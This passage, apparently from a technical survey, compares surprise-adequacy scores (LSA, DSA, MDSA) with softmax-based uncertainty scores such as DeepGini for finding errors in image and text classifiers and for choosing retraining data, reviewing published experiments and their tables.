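Detection experiments test whether a score separates altered images from original ones, not whether it finds images the network misclassifies. Weiss and colleagues noted this limitation in their own AUCs.

In these experiments, giving a high surprise score to an unaltered image can lower the AUC, even when the network misclassifies that image. The CIFAR-10 network from 2018 misclassified about 1,770 of its 10,000 unaltered test images. A tester would want those images to score high, but the AUC treats them as false alarms. The CIFAR-100 network misclassified nearly half of its unaltered images, so its low AUCs do not prove that the scores are useless for finding errors.

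Conversely, flagging a corrupted digit that the network still reads correctly raises the AUC but reveals no fault. For this reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) argues that detecting unusual inputs is the wrong goal for a safety monitor, which should instead be judged by whether it catches wrong predictions.

### Whether unusual activations are the right thing to measure

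A more radical objection is that a classifier's activations may lack the information needed to recognise new kinds of input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. Testing whether an input has unusual activations is therefore not the same as testing whether it comes from a different source than the training data.

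In the simplest example, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified those three with 95% accuracy. Its activations for pictures of dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats, because training had never required it to distinguish the two. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues also looked at networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and divided the errors of Mahalanobis distance into two main types:

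- Indistinguishable features. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of both ordinary and unusual images, which a real detector could not do. On the harder image sets, even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups.
- Irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions in activation space that best separated a particular set of unusual images raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a tester can't choose them without knowing what to expect.

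They call the first type of error irreducible, which is a little too strong. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, so a method without that limit, such as k-NN, might in principle separate images that a linear classifier can't. The second type is a more direct problem for surprise scores, much like the problem of choosing a layer for an unknown attack.

A better density estimate does not necessarily improve detection. Suppose a single activation has a mean of 0 for ordinary inputs and 2 for unusual ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Under a perfect estimate of the training density, −2 and 2 are equally surprising, although an input at −2 is almost certainly ordinary. Ranking inputs by this surprise gives an AUC of about 0.86, while ranking them by the activation itself gives 0.92. But choosing the second ranking requires knowing in advance that unusual inputs tend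 to have higher activations.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Detection steadily improved as they gradually replaced the estimated covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with a cruder one that ignores how the neurons vary.

Larger models reduced these errors but did not remove them. With the largest version of DINOv2, the error from indistinguishable features stayed above 5% on a difficult test.

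Balachandran responded that some apparent failures come from badly constructed benchmarks, like the one with the memos, and that correcting the data removes them. The corrected experiments still supported the main argument, however. In 19 settings without the mistake, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the unusual inputs separated them with AUCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The activations usually contained the information needed to separate the inputs, but detectors trained only on ordinary data failed to isolate it.

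Other papers accept the diagnosis and propose changing the features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a classifier trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans, discards the information that distinguishes that kind from others. It proposes computing the detector's scores in a representation that keeps this information.

That could work well for a filter that rejects unsuitable images, but it is less suitable for surprise adequacy, which is supposed to measure how unusual an input is to the network under test. If that network responds to a dog exactly as it does to a cat, a score from a different model may show that the image is new, but it does not describe the behaviour of the network under test.

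## Whether surprise adds anything to the model's own uncertainty

A surprise score helps a tester find errors only if the inputs a network gets wrong tend to score higher than those it gets right. To check this, Kim and colleagues sorted test inputs by score and measured accuracy on increasingly large groups, starting with the least surprising inputs. Accuracy fell as they added higher-scoring inputs. In 2023, after experiments on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, they concluded that surprise can be "a reliable predictor" of whether a network is correct. However, they used ImageNet mainly to study sampling, so most of the evidence about errors comes from smaller datasets.

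Like surprise, a classifier's softmax values predict its errors, because wrong answers tend to have lower values than right ones. Reading those values takes almost no computation and requires no training data. If surprise flags the same inputs, a tester has little reason to store 50,000 activation traces. In most comparisons since 2019, ranking inputs by softmax-based scores has revealed errors at least as early as ranking them by surprise.

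### Reading uncertainty from the outputs

Four scores are common. All of them use only the softmax values, written here as p₁, p₂ and so on:

- Maximum softmax probability is the largest of the values. Testers subtract it from 1, so that a higher score means more uncertainty.
- The margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest values, again subtracted from 1.
- Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equal.
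- DeepGini is 1 − Σ pᵢ². If someone drew two classes at random, with the softmax values as probabilities, this is the chance that the two would differ. Feng and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for ordering test inputs.

Here are the scores for three inputs to a classifier with three classes:

| Softmax values | 1 − maximum | 1 − margin | Entropy | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
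| 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The second and third inputs have the same maximum softmax probability. The margin ranks the second as more uncertain because its top two probabilities are closer, while entropy and DeepGini rank the third as more uncertain because its remaining probability is spread over more classes. With only two classes, all four scores give the same order, since each depends only on the larger probability.

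Overconfidence, a common objection to using a network's own uncertainty, matters less for ranking inputs than for estimating the probability of an error. If a network assigns 0.99 to its typical mistakes and 0.999 to its typical correct answers, those probabilities are misleading, but they still correctly rank the mistakes as more uncertain.

### What a distance can register that the outputs miss

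The last layer of a classifier multiplies the trace h of the last hidden layer by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed number for each class, and passes the result to softmax. If the trace changes by v, the input to softmax changes by Wv. The outputs stay the same if Wv is zero or adds the same amount to every class.

With C classes, the outputs can depend on at most C − 1 independent directions in the trace. For a layer of 128 neurons and ten classes, that is 9 directions out of 128. The other 119 have no effect on confidence, but they count in full towards a Euclidean distance.

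A small example shows both the overlap and the difference. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, and the final layer gives class A the first neuron's activation and class B the negative of it. The training traces are at (2, 0) for class A and (−2, 0) for class B. The network assigns all five of these inputs to class A:

| Trace | Softmax value for A | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), same as training | 0.98 | 0 |
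| (1, 0), part of the way to B | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| (0.2, 0), near the boundary | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| (2, 6), far off in the ignored direction | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| (8, 0), far off on A's side | over 0.9999 | 1.5 |

As an input moves from A towards the boundary, both scores rise together, so surprise adds little there. The last two inputs are unlike anything in training, yet the network is as confident as ever about one and more confident about the other. DSA ranks both of them well above the input near the boundary. That is a good order if unfamiliar inputs cause most of the errors, and a poor one if most errors occur near boundaries. (DSA can also give an ambiguous input and a novel one the same score, as an earlier example showed.)

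The overlap between the two kinds of score may also depend on how long the network has trained. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The traces of each class gather around the class mean, the class means become equally far apart, and the final layer's weights line up with those means.

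If the collapse were complete, every training trace would equal its class mean. The second distance in DSA would then be the same for every class, so DSA would be the distance to the predicted class's mean divided by a constant. The training traces would also differ only in the C − 1 directions that the outputs respond to. For an ordinary test input whose trace stays close to those directions, a distance score would use little information that softmax does not already use. Real networks only approach this state, so a distance score could still add some information.

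### Two early comparisons that disagree

In *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) trained four classifiers on MNIST digits and tested them on EMNIST, a larger collection in the same format. They ordered the test images by each score and measured how early the misclassified images appeared, on a scale where 100 is a perfect order.

| Network and its accuracy on EMNIST | Softmax entropy | Dropout, 100 runs | DSA, last layer | DSA, last two layers |
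|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 95.74% | 94.80 | 93.57 | 94.26 | 92.80 |
| B, 89.66% | 91.10 | 91.21 | 90.99 | 87.06 |
| C, 86.14% | 89.30 | 89.35 | 88.98 | 89.26 |
| D, 72.90% | 87.90 | 88.02 | 88.13 | 87.77 |

(Dropout here means running the network many times with random neurons switched off and measuring how uncertain the averaged outputs are.)

With traces from the last layer, DSA stayed within 0.54 points of softmax entropy. Such close agreement is plausible for traces taken so near the output. In a retraining trial, 600 images chosen by DSA raised network A's accuracy slightly more than 600 chosen by entropy, but Byun and colleagues did too few runs to test whether the difference was due to chance.

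Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one behind *DeepGauge*, found much less value in surprise in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*. They computed the correlation between each score and whether the network was correct. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.44 for the largest softmax value, −0.07 for LSA and −0.02 for DSA. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 0.49, −0.06 and −0.05. Surprise is expected to correlate negatively with correctness, but these values are close to zero. When they added adversarial images, the correlation for softmax rose to between 0.55 and 0.88, while those for the surprise scores all stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. For selecting retraining data, surprise did about as well as random selection and worse than uncertainty.

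They explained that selecting by surprise gives a diverse set of inputs, which need not lie near class boundaries. This explanation can't be complete, because Byun and colleagues found almost no difference between DSA and softmax, and later studies found DSA far better than chance on the same two datasets.

Ma and colleagues measure the second distance in DSA from the new input, whereas the original definition measures it from the reference trace. This makes their score the reciprocal of the Trust Score, without the filtering. Since the Trust Score was designed to predict errors, this change alone should not have stopped DSA from predicting them. Their definition also uses every neuron in the network, whereas most testers use one deep layer, and that may matter more. Whatever the cause, their result is weak evidence against surprise in general.

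### The replication with 32,200 models

Weiss and Tonella ran a far larger comparison in 2022. To replicate the study that introduced DeepGini, they wrote their own code without looking at the original. They used four tasks: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, and IMDB film reviews, which a transformer classifies as positive or negative. Each task had an ordinary test set and a shifted one that added corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors and badly chosen synonyms. They trained 32,200 models in total and repeated each experiment with 100 separately trained networks.

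The original study used adversarial examples in place of corrupted inputs. Weiss and Tonella thought this put surprise at a disadvantage. Many attacks stop as soon as the model predicts a wrong class, which leaves the softmax values spread over several classes and makes the image easy to detect with any softmax-based score. DeepGini scored over 98% with adversarial images in the original study, but 87.80% on MNIST with corrupted images.

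The study compared DeepGini with 38 other methods, 24 based on neuron coverage, ten on surprise and four on uncertainty. The ten surprise methods used five scores, each in two ways. The first sorted inputs by raw score, with the most surprising first. The second converted the score into surprise coverage with 1,000 intervals and always picked an input that fell into a new interval.

On the ordinary MNIST test set, DSA scored 92.48% as a raw score and roughly 65% as coverage. Weiss and Tonella call the coverage versions "just mildly inferior", but a gap of about 27 points is large. With coverage, the order of inputs becomes arbitrary once every interval is covered, as in the DuFP comparison, and even the first pass mixes many ordinary inputs with the very surprising ones.

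Their measure of success is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If the M errors among N inputs come at positions t₁ to t_M in the list, then

APFD = 1 − (t₁ + … + t_M)/(N·M) + 1/(2N)

With ten inputs and errors at positions 1 and 3, this is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. A random order averages 0.5. A perfect order scores 1 minus half the error rate, which is less than 1 because the errors take up places at the top of the list.

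All surprise scores in this table are raw, and all except DSA use a separate estimate for each predicted class. MLSA and MMDSA are the multimodal versions of LSA and MDSA. "Shifted" test sets include corrupted inputs.

| Score | MNIST | MNIST, shifted | Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, shifted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, shifted | IMDB | IMDB, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 92.48 | 69.73 | 76.71 | 71.48 | 61.17 | 57.93 | 66.20 | 65.18 |
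| LSA | 87.47 | 65.13 | 60.99 | 64.26 | 49.77 | 47.28 | 55.83 | 56.14 |
| MDSA | 89.86 | 68.64 | 64.34 | 64.29 | 56.13 | 52.98 | 65.78 | 64.14 |
| MLSA | 89.59 | 69.16 | 64.06 | 63.08 | 52.69 | 50.73 | 55.95 | 57.60 |
| MMDSA | 79.94 | 66.28 | 56.23 | 63.90 | 51.39 | 48.90 | 60.43 | 60.80 |
| DeepGini | 98.22 | 87.80 | 86.35 | 72.36 | 70.89 | 68.90 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
| Maximum softmax | 98.22 | 88.09 | 86.42 | 72.26 | 70.81 | 68.79 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
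| Margin | 98.21 | 88.61 | 86.28 | 71.80 | 70.55 | 68.47 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
| Entropy | 98.20 | 87.27 | 86.03 | 72.47 | 70.97 | 69.03 | 73.52 | 68.93 |
| Dropout | 97.35 | 90.59 | 83.71 | 73.07 | – | – | 60.38 | 56.56 |
| Neuron coverage | 43.83 | 48.71 | 42.46 | 45.80 | 48.88 | 46.70 | 26.55 | 30.82 |

DeepGini beat every surprise score on all eight test sets. DSA was always the best surprise score, but it trailed DeepGini by margins ranging from 0.9 points on shifted Fashion-MNIST to 18.1 points on shifted MNIST. Plain neuron coverage was worse than random ordering on every set.

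The CIFAR-10 figures look low partly because the networks got about 31% of the images wrong, which limits the highest possible figure to about 85%. Converting the figures to AUCs for separating wrong answers from right ones gives about 0.80 for DeepGini, 0.66 for DSA and 0.50 for LSA. LSA was no better than guessing on this task, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that surprise reliably predicts errors.

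Weiss and Tonella were most surprised that maximum softmax probability performed about as well as DeepGini. The two were within 0.3 points of each other on every test set, and after correcting for 741 pairwise comparisons, Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference among the softmax-based scores. Feng and colleagues had argued for DeepGini partly because it has a single highest point, where all classes are equally likely, but Weiss and Tonella proved that maximum softmax probability has the same property. The four softmax scores have identical results on IMDB because it has only two classes.

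### Retraining gains and run time in the same study

The study also used the scores for active learning, which means choosing unlabelled inputs, labelling them and adding them to the training data. Weiss and Tonella split each test set in two. They chose 20% of one half of the ordinary test set, or 10% of one half of the shifted set, retrained the network with those inputs, and measured accuracy on the other half. The lower rows give the gain over a random choice of the same size, in percentage points, on the shifted test sets:

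| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before retraining | 93.68% | 72.17% | 64.74% | 80.28% |
| Accuracy with a random choice | 95.52% | 75.20% | 65.66% | 81.45% |
| DSA | +0.80 | +1.41 | +0.38 | +0.48 |
| LSA | +0.11 | +0.78 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| MDSA | +0.04 | +0.64 | +0.36 | +0.47 |
| MLSA | +0.17 | +0.62 | +0.12 | +0.32 |
| MMDSA | +0.17 | +0.74 | +0.10 | +0.37 |
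| DeepGini | +0.89 | +1.30 | +0.57 | +0.37 |
| Maximum softmax | +0.90 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +0.38 |
| Dropout | +1.22 | +1.53 | – | +0.35 |

DSA does much better here than it did at finding errors. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the simple uncertainty scores. On the film reviews, both DSA and MDSA beat DeepGini by only about a tenth of a percentage point, though Weiss and Tonella call that a clear win.

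One possible reason surprise did better at choosing inputs for retraining is that a network gains most from inputs that its training data lacked. Surprise is closer to a measure of this than of whether the network will get an input wrong, which is what matters to a tester looking for errors. But random selection already supplied most of the improvement. On the ordinary test sets, the largest published gain over random selection was 0.29 points.

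These are the times for ordering an MNIST test set, in seconds:

| DSA | Dropout | LSA | MMDSA | MLSA | MDSA | DeepGini or maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,060 | 221 | 152 | 134 | 107 | 60 | 1 |

DSA took over 17 minutes, far longer than in the 2021 timings of the faster code, probably in part because each trace had 1,600 numbers. DeepGini took hardly any time beyond running the network.

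### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*MetaSel* compares methods for finding errors in 68 image classifiers, each trained on ordinary images and then fine-tuned on a smaller set of corrupted ones. It measures how many errors each method finds when a tester can label only 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the test set. The paper's own method, also called MetaSel, is a small model that learns to predict errors from the classifier's outputs before and after fine-tuning. The baselines are ten existing methods, including LSA, DSA and MDSA.

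The published results for medium corruption list the best baseline in each of 92 cases, and it was never a surprise score. One of the three simple softmax scores was best in six cases, and an ensemble method called Meta-model was best in 43.

DATIS, which came first in 27 cases, is more revealing because it also compares activation traces with the training data. It finds the nearest training traces, gives closer ones more weight, and adds up the weights for each class. Its score is the total for the strongest rival class divided by the total for the predicted class. DATIS first rescales the weights to add up to 1, so an input does not score high merely for being far from all the training data. It therefore uses distances to measure ambiguity and mostly discards novelty. This suggests that activation traces contain useful information about errors, but that the surprise scores capture it poorly.

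Computing time is less of an obstacle to using surprise than the 2022 measurements suggest. In the MetaSel experiments, MDSA took 1.1 seconds for MNIST, about as long as DeepGini. For a 152-layer network on CIFAR-100, it took 48 seconds, compared with 27 for DeepGini and 228 for DSA.

The September 2026 paper by Li and colleagues compares DuFP, which adds an ambiguity score to an atypicality score, with 23 baselines. On the clean CIFAR-10 test set, DuFP scored 78.8, DeepGini 77.2 and maximum softmax probability 77.1, while the six surprise baselines scored between 49.7 and 53.0. These surprise figures shouldn't count for much because they come from coverage. Li and colleagues cited the 2022 replication as their precedent, but that study had found that raw surprise scores worked better than coverage.

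Liu and colleagues published the most favourable recent numbers for surprise. Their method, NCIP, measures how much a network's softmax values for an input changed over 30 saved stages of training, and adds the margin at the final stage. They tested it on 14 combinations of dataset and network, including two text datasets. They scored each ordering of the inputs by the area under its curve of errors found, divided by the area for a perfect ordering, so the best possible score is 1. The first two columns average the 14 combinations, and the last averages six networks on a mix of four attacks.

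| Score | Clean data, whole list | Clean data, first 500 inputs | Adversarial data, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.556 | 0.165 | 0.834 |
| LSA | 0.799 | 0.572 | 0.886 |
| DSA | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.898 |
| DeepGini | 0.883 | 0.647 | 0.895 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.883 | 0.649 | 0.895 |
| NCIP | 0.909 | 0.701 | 0.937 |

Over the whole list, DSA nearly matched DeepGini and beat it for six of the 14 combinations. For the first 500 inputs, which matter most when labels are expensive, DeepGini was ahead in all 14. Liu and colleagues group LSA and DSA with coverage-guided methods, but they almost certainly sorted by the raw scores, because DSA reached 0.979 and 0.982 on the two MNIST networks and sorting by coverage could hardly produce such high values.

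DSA therefore ranges from useless to almost as good as softmax, depending on the study. Part of this variation comes from the conversion to coverage, and part may come from the networks. The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2022 replication were about 69% accurate, while the two that Liu and colleagues used were 96% and 89% accurate. If neural collapse makes distances agree with outputs, the gap between DSA and softmax should be smaller in better-trained networks. These results fit that prediction, but no one has varied the training length to test it. If it is correct, DSA would do well in those networks by repeating information that softmax already provides.

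### The case for keeping surprise

A surprise score can perform worse than softmax on every dataset and still catch errors that softmax misses, so comparing their rankings cannot show whether surprise adds information. The best evidence that surprise catches such errors comes from inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

Feinman and colleagues had already found attacks that made a network more certain of its answer while moving its activation trace into a sparse region. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss and colleagues found that surprise scores reliably separated adversarial images from ordinary ones, whereas softmax-based scores did well on MNIST and less well on Fashion-MNIST. They pointed out that the performance of softmax-based scores depends heavily on the attack. These scores detect images that have barely crossed a class boundary but can miss those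 pushed further.

The DuFP experiments show how badly softmax can fail on confident mistakes. The adversarial test sets mixed natural inputs with attacked ones, and a random order again scores about 50:

| Dataset | DeepGini, clean | DuFP, clean | DeepGini, adversarial | DuFP, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 | 87.5 | 51.6 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 49.6 | 55.6 |
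| SVHN | 88.7 | 90.9 | 50.3 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| AGNews (text) | 85.1 | 86.3 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| DBPedia (text) | 90.7 | 95.6 | 82.7 | 84.7 |

On three of the image datasets, DeepGini was no better than chance at ordering the adversarial set, and a method based on activation traces did somewhat better. On clean data, the advantage was mostly small. The highest possible score is also lower on the adversarial sets than on the clean ones, because more of the inputs are errors.

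In the 2022 replication, DSA had its largest deficit on a shifted test set, even though surprise would be expected to do best when inputs differ from the training data. This weakens the argument for using surprise on shifted data. Corruption may push many images towards class boundaries, where softmax also detects them.

A tester also learns something different from a high surprise score than from low softmax confidence, which can mean either that an input is inherently ambiguous or that the network has seen nothing like it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) treats this conflation as a real failure of softmax, but notes that most critics have made their case only informally. Even on one dataset where softmax confidence did only modestly, it detected unfamiliar inputs with an AUC of 84%. The paper also suggests that if a classifier's accuracy is high in both training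 and testing, the data contains little inherent ambiguity. Low confidence then more likely points to unfamiliar inputs, and the tester has less need for surprise.

Surprise has the fewest alternatives in regression. A network that outputs a steering angle has no softmax values, so none of the four scores can be computed, but LSA and MDSA still work. The obvious alternative is dropout. Byun and colleagues tried it on two versions of TaxiNet, which uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its heading error. With 100 runs per image, dropout scored 86.16 and 77.56 on their scale, where 100 is a perfect ordering. The images it ranked as most uncertain included some near an intersection with no visible centre line. They measured surprise only with DSA, which needs classes, so the experiment doesn't show whether LSA or MDSA would have done better than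 dropout.

### Matching inputs on confidence

A direct test would compare inputs about which the network is equally confident. Suppose 1,000 test inputs all have a largest softmax value between 0.94 and 0.96, and the network gets 50 of them wrong. If surprise adds nothing, the 100 most surprising of these inputs should contain about five errors. If they contain 20, surprise helps predict errors in a way that the largest softmax value does not. The test should also match inputs on margin and entropy, because two inputs with the same largest value can differ in both.

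Another version of the test is to fit a model that predicts errors from all the softmax scores, then add surprise as an input and check whether predictions improve on fresh data. Either test should include mistakes on ordinary inputs as well as adversarial ones, because a few extreme adversarial images could otherwise produce the whole effect.

None of the comparisons above matches ordinary inputs in this way, though such a study may exist elsewhere. Li and colleagues came closest to the second version when they varied how much weight DuFP gives to atypicality. Performance peaked at an intermediate weight, so atypicality added something to ambiguity. They chose a weight of 0.2 for most datasets, but only 0.01 for ImageNet-100, where each of the 100 classes has few training examples. However, DuFP computes both scores from activation traces, so the experiment shows that atypicality adds to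 a distance-based measure of ambiguity, but not whether it adds to softmax.

Ma and colleagues ran something close to a matched test in 2019, apparently unintentionally. They attacked 100 images in small steps and kept the first version of each that the network got wrong, along with the version from the step before, which it still got right. The two versions are almost identical but lie on either side of a class boundary, so the largest softmax value barely separated them. Its correlation with correctness on CIFAR-10 was 0.17. Surprise did no better, with correlations of 0.16 for LSA and 0.04 for DSA, both in the wrong direction. Two dropout-based scores reached 0.76 and 0.79 in absolute value, so surprise missed information that was available beyond softmax. On Fashion-MNIST, no score separated the pairs. The doubts about how this study computed DSA also apply here, and surprise is least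 useful for images one step from a boundary.

A proper matched test would now take little computation, because Weiss and Tonella released their trained models and the scores they had calculated. A researcher could sort the existing results by confidence without training any new networks.

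## Choosing retraining data by surprise

Developers usually fix a neural network's errors by training it further on new examples, because there is no faulty line of code to edit. Labelling those examples costs money, so it matters which ones the developer picks. In their 2020 study at Hyundai, Kim and colleagues suggested picking them by surprise. The best-known evidence for this is a gain of "up to 77.5%", reported in the 2018 paper that introduced surprise adequacy. But in the 2022 replication by Weiss and Tonella, DSA beat a random choice by at most 1.4 percentage points.

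### The 2018 experiment

Kim and colleagues retrained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers on adversarial images from each of the five attacks. They also retrained Dave-2, a steering network, on road scenes with altered lighting or with black rectangles over part of the view. For each kind of image, they took these steps:

1. They scored the altered images and chose an upper limit, U, for the surprise score.
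2. They defined four overlapping ranges of surprise, which all started at 0 and ended at a quarter of U, half of U, three quarters of U, and U itself.
3. They picked 100 images at random from each range and trained the existing network on them for five more epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training examples.)
4. They measured the retrained network's accuracy on the whole set of altered images or, for Dave-2, its mean squared error.
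5. They repeated the retraining 20 times and averaged the results.

They expected wider ranges of surprise to give better networks because the images would be more diverse. The full range gave the best network in 13 of the 23 combinations of network, score and image type, compared with about six expected by chance. It was not best in any of the three Dave-2 combinations.

These are some of the accuracies on attacked images, in per cent:

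| Network, attack and score | Before retraining | Lowest quarter | Lowest half | Lowest three quarters | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, DSA | 11.65 | 15.60 | 19.67 | 26.37 | 27.69 |
| MNIST, FGSM, LSA | 11.65 | 25.81 | 28.45 | 29.66 | 23.70 |
| MNIST, BIM-B, DSA | 9.38 | 9.90 | 9.40 | 40.81 | 40.94 |
| MNIST, C&W, DSA | 8.92 | 12.80 | 12.46 | 12.37 | 13.61 |
| MNIST, C&W, LSA | 8.92 | 92.51 | 92.55 | 92.41 | 92.56 |
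| CIFAR-10, BIM-B, DSA | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

### Where the 77.5% comes from

The headline figure, a 77.5% relative increase in accuracy, comes from the first row. Accuracy was 15.60% with the narrowest range and 27.69% with the full range, a difference of 12 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the higher accuracy as 28.69%, which must be a misprint, because the increase would then be 83.9%.) The better of the two networks still misclassified 72% of the FGSM images.

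The second row shows the same network and attack with LSA in place of DSA. There the full range was the worst of the four. The largest gain depends on which surprise score the tester uses, but this is not clear from the abstract alone.

Some of the 13 wins are also fragile. In the last row, the full range won with an average accuracy of 0.60% and a standard deviation of 1.76 points. Two runs at about 5.9% and 18 runs at 0.01% would produce those figures, so this win probably comes from two lucky runs.

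*Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a literature review carried out with the company Axis Communications, nevertheless turned the claim into a rule that practitioners should retrain a classifier on inputs sampled by surprise adequacy to improve its accuracy. Axis had compared surprise adequacy with other measures and chosen a different one, partly because the surprise calculations did not scale to its dataset.

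### What the four ranges compare

Picking 100 images at random from the full range is almost the same as picking them at random from all the altered images, since it leaves out only those that score outside the limits. The condition that won most often therefore hardly used surprise to select images. Its 13 wins suggest that leaving out the more surprising images tends to make retraining less effective, but not that choosing by surprise is better than choosing at random.

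The full range also provides a check on the data, because LSA and DSA then select from nearly the same pool and should lead to similar accuracies. On MNIST, the accuracies differ by four percentage points or less for four of the attacks, but for C&W the accuracy is 92.56% with LSA and 13.61% with DSA. Surprise can hardly explain that gap, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, such as the training settings.

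A wider range also raises both the average surprise of the images and their variety. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average surprise in the four ranges is 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50, and the spread grows in the same proportion. An improvement could therefore come from more variety, as Kim and colleagues supposed, or from more surprising images. Comparing images that score 40 to 60 with images that score 0 to 100 would isolate the effect of variety, because both groups average 50, while comparing 0 to 20 with 80 to 100 would isolate the effect of the level of surprise.

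The overlap between ranges makes any effect harder to see. Each range covers a fixed part of the span of scores, however many images fall within it. If 80% of the images score in the lowest quarter of that span, about 80 of the 100 images drawn from the full range will come from that quarter too, and the training sets for the two ranges will hardly differ.

### The 2023 repetition

In 2023, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more classifiers, for SVHN and CIFAR-100, and with MDSA as a third score. They reported that the full range was best in 39 of 66 combinations. Their total seems to include JSMA attacks on CIFAR-100, for which they give no results. In the published tables, the full range is best in 36 of 63 combinations. Either way, the share is just under 60%, about the same as in 2018.

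The differences between ranges, however, were mostly small or inconsistent:

| Network, attack and score | Before retraining | Lowest quarter | Lowest half | Lowest three quarters | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, DSA | 12.29 | 24.57 | 28.03 | 27.67 | 28.86 |
| MNIST, BIM-B, LSA | 0.87 | 21.36 | 18.51 | 16.21 | 14.89 |
| MNIST, C&W, LSA | 9.66 | 11.95 | 11.84 | 11.91 | 15.17 |
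| SVHN, C&W, DSA | 0.00 | 85.86 | 85.79 | 85.92 | 86.10 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W, MDSA | 2.32 | 34.70 | 43.51 | 45.24 | 46.30 |
| CIFAR-100, BIM-A, MDSA | 44.36 | 41.34 | 40.04 | 39.42 | 39.86 |

In the case behind the headline figure, the relative gain fell from 77.5% to 17.5%. The 92% accuracy for LSA on C&W images did not recur either. For BIM-B images on MNIST, widening the LSA range steadily lowered accuracy.

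Wider ranges helped most clearly for C&W images on CIFAR-10, where the narrowest range was 9 to 12 points worse than the full range with all three scores. Using the lowest half of the range was enough to close most of that gap. This is a reason not to retrain only on the least surprising images, but little reason to seek out the most surprising ones.

On CIFAR-100, retraining lowered accuracy on FGSM and BIM-A images whichever range the retraining images came from. Even the best of the four ranges could therefore leave the network worse than before. In four of the 36 combinations in which the full range did best, the retrained network was no better than the original.

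For Dave-2, the full range was best in all six combinations, whereas in 2018 it was best in none. Most of the improvement came from retraining itself, whichever range was used. On scenes with one black rectangle, retraining with the narrowest LSA range reduced the error from 0.152 to 0.071, and retraining with the full range reduced it to 0.059.

Kim and colleagues rightly withdrew much of their earlier claim. They wrote that surprise "alone likely is not enough to effectively guide retraining" and called for a clearer baseline. They also suggested that the amount of earlier training may matter, since almost any new data helps a poorly trained network, while the choice of data makes little difference to a well-trained one.

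### Unfamiliar inputs and useful ones

Kim and colleagues explained the weak results by saying that high surprise is necessary but not sufficient for an input to be worth adding. In their view, high surprise indicates that the training data lacked such an input, but other inputs may be more important for retraining.

A surprising input is not necessarily useful for retraining. A photograph of static would be very surprising, but learning to label it would not help a network recognise road signs. An unusual image that the network already classifies correctly may not teach it much either.

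An input can be useful for retraining even if its surprise score is low. In the earlier example of a network that responded to dogs much as it did to cats, many of the dogs would get low surprise scores even though the training data lacked labelled pictures of dogs. Inputs close to a class boundary can also be useful without being unfamiliar, which is why uncertainty is a common way to choose training data. High surprise is one of several signs that an input may be worth labelling.

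### Comparisons with a random choice

A direct test of whether surprise is useful for choosing retraining data must compare it with retraining on the same number of randomly chosen inputs. Byun and colleagues included this baseline in their 2019 study, but with too few runs to conclude much.

Durán, Felderer and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, compared LSA, DSA, neuron coverage and random order. They used German traffic signs in 43 classes and photographs of natural scenes in six, and made adversarial versions of both with FGSM. They tried three ways of retraining:

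- starting from scratch on the original and adversarial images together;
- continuing from the trained weights on both kinds of image;
- continuing from the trained weights on adversarial images alone.

The last of these, with the images ordered by surprise, gave the best combination of accuracy, number of inputs needed and computing time. This is better evidence for choosing retraining data by surprise than either experiment by Kim and colleagues. The adversarial images for retraining came from the training set and those for testing from the test set, so no image was used for both. The test set also included the unaltered images, which Kim and colleagues had left out of their retraining results.

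But a single accuracy figure for ordinary and attacked images combined can hide a drop in accuracy on the ordinary ones. The study also used only one attack and did not compare surprise with softmax uncertainty. Durán and colleagues called for more studies before drawing firm conclusions.

### Old attacks and new ones

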